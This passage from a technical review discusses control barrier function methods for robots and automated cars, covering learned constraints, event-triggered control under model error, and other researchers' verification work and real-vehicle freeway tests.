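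In simulations of whole drives among single circles, the robot reached all eight test destinations, and every QP had a solution. Around the overlapping circles, it escaped the notch where a robot with learned parameters got stuck, but it reached its destination only "in most cases". Some of its paths were unreasonable because the learned constraint was too restrictive. Parameter learning avoids such detours.

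### A small robot and a simulated overtaking

Xiao and colleagues tried both methods on an iRobot Create 2, a small wheeled robot, in a 5-by-5-metre arena. The robot had to drive to two targets and back, and the map of obstacles changed when it reached the first target. A motion-capture system located both the robot and the obstacles, so the experiment did not test whether the robot could find obstacles with its own sensors. The robot's speed readings had an uncertainty of about 0.03 metres per second, and the researchers loosened the braking limit in the QP to allow for this and other errors. They compare the robot's path with the simulated one but do not report the number of runs or the failure rate, so the experiment shows that the controller can run on a real robot but not how reliable it is.

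They also applied sampling learning to a simulated car travelling at 28 metres per second as it approached another moving at a constant 16. The car had the same weak controls as the robot and could brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared. To match the other car's speed by braking alone, it would have needed 24 seconds and a gap of 144 metres, so it was important to steer early. Without a learned constraint, the QP became infeasible. After six rounds of training, the car overtook and every QP had a solution. This was a single scenario, and the test would have been harder if the slower car had braked or changed lanes.

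### Controlling a machine with an inaccurate model

Neither kind of learning removes the need for an accurate model of the machine. In their 2021 paper on unknown dynamics, the subject of chapter 7, Xiao and colleagues use a rough model and correct it while the machine is running, with no training beforehand. The method is event-triggered, like one of the merging schemes described earlier, and works as follows:

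1. The designer writes an approximate control-affine model with the same relative degree as the real machine. The computer runs this model alongside the machine and gives both the same control. The error e is the measured state minus the model's state.
2. The designer sets limits on e, on its rate of change, and on how far the model's state may move before the next update.
3. The computer finds the worst value that each part of the CBF condition could take within those limits. It then solves a QP in which the control must satisfy the condition even with all these worst values together.
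4. The machine applies that control until one of the quantities reaches its limit. The computer then resets the model's state to the measured state, corrects the model's drift f by the measured error in its rate of change, and solves a new QP.

As long as all the quantities stay within their limits, the real situation is never worse than the one in the QP, so the CBF condition holds between updates as well as at them.

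The robot heading for a wall on an unmodelled slope illustrates this, again with invented numbers. As before, α(b) is 0.5b and the slope adds 0.1 metres per second towards the wall. Suppose the designer allows for errors of up to 0.1 metres in position and 0.2 metres per second in speed, and a movement of 0.5 metres between updates. When the robot is four metres from the wall, the distance before the next update could fall to 4 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 3.4 metres, and the robot could be moving 0.2 metres per second faster than the model predicts. The QP therefore limits u to 0.5 × 3.4 − 0.2 = 1.5 metres per second, compared with 2 for a controller that assumes its model is exact. After a third of a second the model has moved 0.5 metres, which triggers an update. The controller measures the true distance, 3.47 metres, and adds the missing 0.1 metres per second to the model.

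These limits are too conservative. The QP makes the robot back away whenever an update shows it is less than about a metre from the wall. *Toward model-free safety-critical control with humans in the loop* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by shrinking the permitted movement between updates as b falls.

The limits on the error are thresholds that trigger a new QP, and the designer can choose them without knowing in advance how wrong the model is. Tighter limits require more frequent updates but allow the controller to be less cautious. The designer must still know the relative degree and, if the sensors are noisy, a bound on the measurement error. The machine also needs sensors for the rates of change, which in ACC include the second derivative of the gap, a quantity that is hard to measure well. The controller must also detect promptly when a quantity reaches its limit.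 A sensor that takes 20 readings a second can be up to 0.05 seconds late, and a sudden change such as a patch of ice could push the error past its limit in that time.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method on ACC with a model whose friction coefficients were two to three times the real ones. Random disturbances changed the gap's closing speed by up to 2 metres per second and reduced the effect of the engine and brakes by up to 10%. A standard controller that solved a QP every 0.1 seconds let the car come too close, even when it reset the model to the measured state at every step. The event-triggered controller kept the minimum distance while solving about half as many QPs. Its commands varied strongly, but they were smoother when the disturbances were ten times smaller. In *Safety-critical control for systems with unknown dynamics*, Xiao, Belta and Cassandras provide code for an ACC demonstration.

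The method does not guarantee that its QPs have a solution. Planning for the worst case makes the constraint stricter and so more likely to conflict with the car's braking limit. The simulated car could brake at 0.6 g, compared with 0.4 g or less in the car-following tests described earlier, so the simulation was not a demanding test of feasibility. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues still listed feasibility as an open problem, both for this method and for CBFs in general.

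### Sharing the road with human drivers

An automated car also does not know how a nearby human driver will behave. Xiao and colleagues propose treating the driver as a black box, so the automated car measures the driver's position and speed but does not model the driver's decisions. Li, Cassandras and Xiao instead use a simple model of the human-driven car and correct it at each update. They presented this work, *Safe Optimal Interactions Between Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, at the American Control Conference in July 2024.

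In their simulation, an automated car stuck behind a slow vehicle moves into the fast lane, where it can merge ahead of or behind a human-driven car. It must keep other vehicles out of an ellipse around itself that grows with its speed. At 30 metres per second, the ellipse extends 18 metres ahead and behind and 3 metres to each side. As with the speed-dependent gap in merging, a plain CBF is enough, so the car doesn't have to measure the other driver's acceleration.

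Li and colleagues first let the other car steer and accelerate at random. An ordinary controller, which solved a QP every 0.05 seconds, violated the safe distance even when it had the other car's true dynamics, but the event-triggered controller did not. Part of the improvement must therefore come from accounting for the time between updates rather than from estimating the other car's behaviour. The event-triggered controller took 24.0 milliseconds to compute its control, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the ordinary one.

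People then drove the other car through a computer interface, with ten runs each of aggressive, hesitant and conservative driving. The automated car always merged behind the aggressive drivers and ahead of the conservative ones, and took less than 4 seconds on average. With hesitant drivers it merged ahead in five runs and behind in five, and took 8.8 seconds on average. It never violated the safe distance in the thirty runs, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of almost one in ten. The paper's conclusion that automated cars "can always guarantee safety" around human drivers is too strong, because a driver could still leave the QP with no solution.

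### Barrier functions inside neural networks

In the book's methods, the QP is separate from the learned components. Xiao has also worked on building CBFs into neural networks, a combination the tutorial names as a direction for future work. *BarrierNet* (2023) makes the QP the last layer of a network. The earlier layers process the sensor data and adjust the HOCBF's penalties to the current situation, and the training signal passes through the QP to reach them. Chapter 5's parameter learning instead fixes one set of values for each type of obstacle before the robot starts. *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (2023), which the tutorial cites, uses CBFs to constrain a network's parameters or inputs so that its output meets a specification. *SafeDiffuser* (2025) extends the idea to diffusion models, which can plan a path by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps.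 It adds CBF constraints to these steps so that the finished path satisfies the safety requirement. The CBF here constrains how the plan changes during the computation, whereas in the book it constrains how the machine moves, so the robot still needs a controller that can follow the plan.

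## How other researchers have used, criticised and tested the approach

The book itself has attracted little public comment. No journal seems to have reviewed it, and no university seems to have put it on a published reading list. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's 2025 course *Safe Autonomy*, which covers neural networks and control, has no required textbook and draws on two free books instead.

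In April 2026, the index ScienceGate counted 32 citations of the book, which it rates as almost 17 times the average for comparable publications. That comparison may be unreliable, because ScienceGate's keywords for the book include "Cell biology" and "Law". Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, cite the book as a general source on CBFs rather than for a particular method. This evidence does not make the book a standard reference. Most of its methods first appeared in journals and at conferences, and the criticisms below are of that earlier work.

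### Showing that a control always exists

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many papers skip the hardest step, which is checking that a permitted control always exists. They take a geometric function, such as the distance to an obstacle, impose the CBF condition in a QP and quote the invariance theorem. This shows only that the robot stays safe as long as a permitted control exists.

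Kim's example, like the one used earlier, is a robot accelerating towards a wall. If its brakes can decelerate it at a, it can stop in time only if b ≥ v²/(2a). A robot touching the wall still satisfies b ≥ 0, however fast it is moving into it. The class K functions need checking too, because a poor choice can leave the QP without a solution even when the robot could still stop in time.

Kim also discounts many successful demonstrations because they use "passively safe" machines. If a robot arm is modelled as controlled directly by its speed, a zero command stops it, and even a crude geometric constraint keeps it away from a fixed obstacle. This objection doesn't apply to the book's main examples, because a car or wheeled robot controlled by its acceleration keeps rolling when the command is zero. Chapters 4 to 6 also deal with control limits at length. However, the learned constraint in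 chapter 5 mostly offers a high success rate in tests, which Kim doesn't accept as a safety guarantee.

Sum-of-squares programming can supply a proof in some cases. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 is (x − 1)² + 1. To verify an HOCBF, a computer looks for a controller u(x) and two sums of squares, s₀ and s₁, such that

ψₘ(x, u(x)) = s₀(x) + s₁(x)ψₘ₋₁(x).

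The right side cannot be negative where ψₘ₋₁ ≥ 0, so the controller satisfies the HOCBF constraint there. The full program also includes terms for the machine's operating range and control limits.

Clark had already applied the technique to CBFs, including some of high relative degree, in *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2021). The first version of Pond and Hale's *Verification and Synthesis Methods for High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2025) still described computational methods for HOCBFs as lacking. The technique is difficult to apply to HOCBFs because the unknowns in the program must appear linearly, whereas each class K function in an HOCBF is nested inside the next.

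In the current version of *Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions*, Pond and Hale (2025) therefore compute the class K functions in order, using α₁ to find α₂ and so on up the chain. They solve the last program for the final class K function and a polynomial controller that respects the control limits. If every program has a solution, the QP is feasible throughout the verified set. In simulation, the method found all 14 class K functions for a system with seven HOCBFs of relative degree two.

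For the robot and the wall, their upper bound on α₁(b) is √(2ab), which is Kim's stopping condition written as a speed limit. A function can stay below this bound and, at some distances, still require harder braking than the robot can manage. For example, if the robot can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and α₁(b) = 2b, it may drive at 4 metres per second when it is two metres from the wall, but it must then brake at 8 to stay within the falling speed limit. The last program has to rule out such cases.

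The method requires polynomial dynamics. The equations of the book's wheeled robot contain the sine and cosine of its heading, so the designer would first have to rewrite the equations, for example by treating the sine and cosine as extra states. Failing to find a solution doesn't prove the machine is unsafe. *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also warns that sum-of-squares programs become intractable in practice as they grow. The book's derivation of a speed cap for ACC is a proof of the same kind, done by hand for one machine.

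### States where the control has no effect

An HOCBF can also fail when the brakes are unlimited. Ong, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints*, consider a machine that controls its acceleration u and must stay within one metre of the midpoint of a track. With x as its position and v as its speed, a natural choice is b = 1 − x². If both class K functions are the identity, the HOCBF constraint is

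1 − x² − 4xv − 2v² − 2xu ≥ 0.

At the midpoint x is zero and u disappears from the constraint, so the relative degree is two everywhere except there. The constraint becomes 1 − 2v² ≥ 0, which is false above 0.71 metres per second. A robot crossing the midpoint at 1 metre per second could stop within the track by braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, but no control satisfies the constraint there. The QP also behaves badly near the midpoint, making the same robot accelerate forwards at 48 metres per second squared one centimetre before it and brake at 52 one centimetre after it.

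Researchers usually avoid this by assuming that the relative degree is the same throughout the safe set. Gessow, Ong and colleagues (2026) write in *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* that the original HOCBF work relied mainly on this assumption to show that a suitable control exists. In the track example, the designer could satisfy the assumption by writing two requirements, 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0. The parameter-adaptive CBF of chapter 6 offers another solution, because its extra term b·ν equals ν at the midpoint, so a large enough ν satisfies the constraint.

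Ong and colleagues instead build a new function h, which they call a rectified CBF. In one version, h equals b where ψ₁ ≥ 0 and b − ψ₁² where ψ₁ < 0, so the correction takes effect only when the machine approaches the edge too fast. At the midpoint ψ₁ is positive at any speed, so h = b, and the plain CBF condition holds whatever the control. Because a single function now describes the safe set, existing robustness results for ordinary CBFs apply to it, whereas an HOCBF's safe set is an intersection and needs separate proofs. However, the theory places no limit on the size of the control, so a rectified CBF can still require more braking than a car has.

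The same paper criticises the integral HOCBF, the book's method for machines whose controls appear in different derivatives, because the method makes the original control effort hard to analyse or minimise.

Gessow and colleagues extend HOCBFs to requirements on a matrix, such as keeping all its eigenvalues non-negative. They test this on a robot that must move so that its measurements keep giving it enough information about its position. The smallest eigenvalue is unsuitable as b because it has kinks where two eigenvalues cross, and a CBF must be differentiable. The matrix version avoids differentiating eigenvalues. It also lets the optimiser adjust how fast the barrier may decay, so the control only has to be able to influence the smallest eigenvalue. The book's chapter abstracts don't mention an equivalent method.

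### The number of parameters

An HOCBF needs as many class K functions as its relative degree, and the designer must tune each one. Xu and Alrifaee (2025), in *High-Order Control Barrier Functions: Insights and a Truncated Taylor-Based Formulation*, propose a version that needs only one. It uses a Taylor series to predict b one control period ahead and limits how much b may fall by then. For relative degree two, a control period T and a linear class K function of slope k, the constraint is

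T·b' + ½T²·b'' + k·b ≥ 0,

plus an allowance for the error in the series.

This saves less than it seems to. Without the allowance, the constraint is the same as that of an HOCBF with two linear functions whose slopes add up to 2/T. With T = 0.01 seconds and k = 0.01, the slopes are about 1 and 199. The control period therefore fixes the second parameter, and the resulting function may be steeper than the designer wants.

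The simulation in the 2025 paper is also an easy test of feasibility, because the robot could accelerate or brake at up to 1,000 metres per second squared, about 100 g. Xu and Alrifaee set the error allowance to roughly zero. In *TTCBF* (2026), they look as many control periods ahead as the relative degree and estimate the worst error in the series. They tested this version on a chain of springs and masses with relative degree six, where an HOCBF would need six functions, and on a robot in a cluttered corridor. An adaptive variant adjusts one gain while the machine runs and has fewer settings than the book's adaptive CBFs.

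The book only partly solves the tuning problem, because the methods in chapters 5 and 6 do not reduce the number of class K functions.

### Errors in the model and the state

In a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Dynamic Safety Under Uncertainty* (2025), Ryan Cosner argues that CBF guarantees can create "false confidence" because they assume a perfectly known model and state. Cosner first allows for bounded errors, which preserves the guarantee but makes the robot very cautious. Machine learning can reduce the caution, but the formal guarantee may be lost.

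A third option is to bound the probability of a violation. Cosner's thesis connects discrete-time CBFs with supermartingales, random quantities whose expected next value is never above their present one. Such results can cover unbounded disturbances, such as normally distributed noise. The thesis applies these methods to a drone carrying a hanging load, a walking humanoid and several robots avoiding one another. The book covers only part of this material, since chapter 7's method still needs a bound on sensor noise.

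Di Gregorio and colleagues study a narrower error: leaving fast dynamics, such as a motor's, out of the model. They prove that a CBF for the simplified model also keeps the full machine safe if the controller maintains a positive safety margin and the fast part settles quickly enough. The permitted starting states then depend on how far the fast part is from equilibrium.

### Tests on real vehicles

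Several groups have used CBFs on full-size vehicles. Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) built a filter that corrects a human driver's steering only when necessary, and it kept a real car in its lane. *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (2022) reports no safety violations in trials on a test track and a public highway. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies CBFs to the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet.

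Gunter, Nice and colleagues at Vanderbilt University have published more revealing results from ordinary traffic. For *Experimental testing of a control barrier function on an automated vehicle*, they drove a 2021 Toyota RAV4 around Nashville, mostly on freeways, in December 2021 and January 2022. The car had to stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead, so b was the gap minus 2v. The CBF constraint was the one from the merging problem, with 2 seconds in place of 1.8 and k = 0.1.

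The researchers deliberately paired the CBF limit with a cruise controller that held a set speed and ignored the car ahead. Twenty times a second, the software took the lower of the cruise controller's command and the CBF limit. A trained driver was ready to take over.

The team recorded 1.9 hours of active control and 106 episodes of car following. In 55 of them the car started too close, for example because another vehicle had cut in. No controller could have prevented that, and the CBF eventually restored the two-second gap every time. But the gap also fell below two seconds after the car had started at a safe distance, reaching a minimum of 1.17 seconds and a maximum shortfall of 8.7 metres. With an exact model and strong enough brakes, such violations could not happen, whatever the car ahead did. Gunter and colleagues suspect errors and delays in the sensors and actuators, and changes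 in road slope.

A small but persistent braking error could explain a violation of that size. If the car always brakes e metres per second squared less than the CBF specifies, the constraint gives b' = −k·b − 2e, and b settles at −2e/k. With k = 0.1, an error of about 0.44 would produce a shortfall of 8.7 metres. Raising k to 0.5 would cut the shortfall to 1.7 metres, but would also let the car close in faster and brake later.

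The team's later paper, *Can control barrier functions keep automated vehicles safe in live freeway traffic?* (2025), analyses 1.17 hours of car following in congested freeway traffic. When the car started from a safe state, it fell short of the required gap by at most 3.4 metres, and by less than 2 metres in 90% of violations. When another vehicle merged in front and left the car more than 5 metres short of the required gap, the car was moving back towards the safe set over 98% of the time. The smallest gap was 11.7 metres, so the car never came near a collision. Gunter and colleagues again found that the actual control differed from the commanded control, and they suggest that the car braked less than the CBF specified.

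About three hours of driving is too little to establish a crash rate, but in that time the invariance guarantee failed on a real car while the CBF still prevented collisions. The two studies tested the general approach rather than the book's particular controllers, since the cars used no HOCBF, adaptive CBF or feasibility constraint. Chapter 7's event-triggered method addresses this kind of model error, but for car following, Xiao and colleagues tested it only in simulation.
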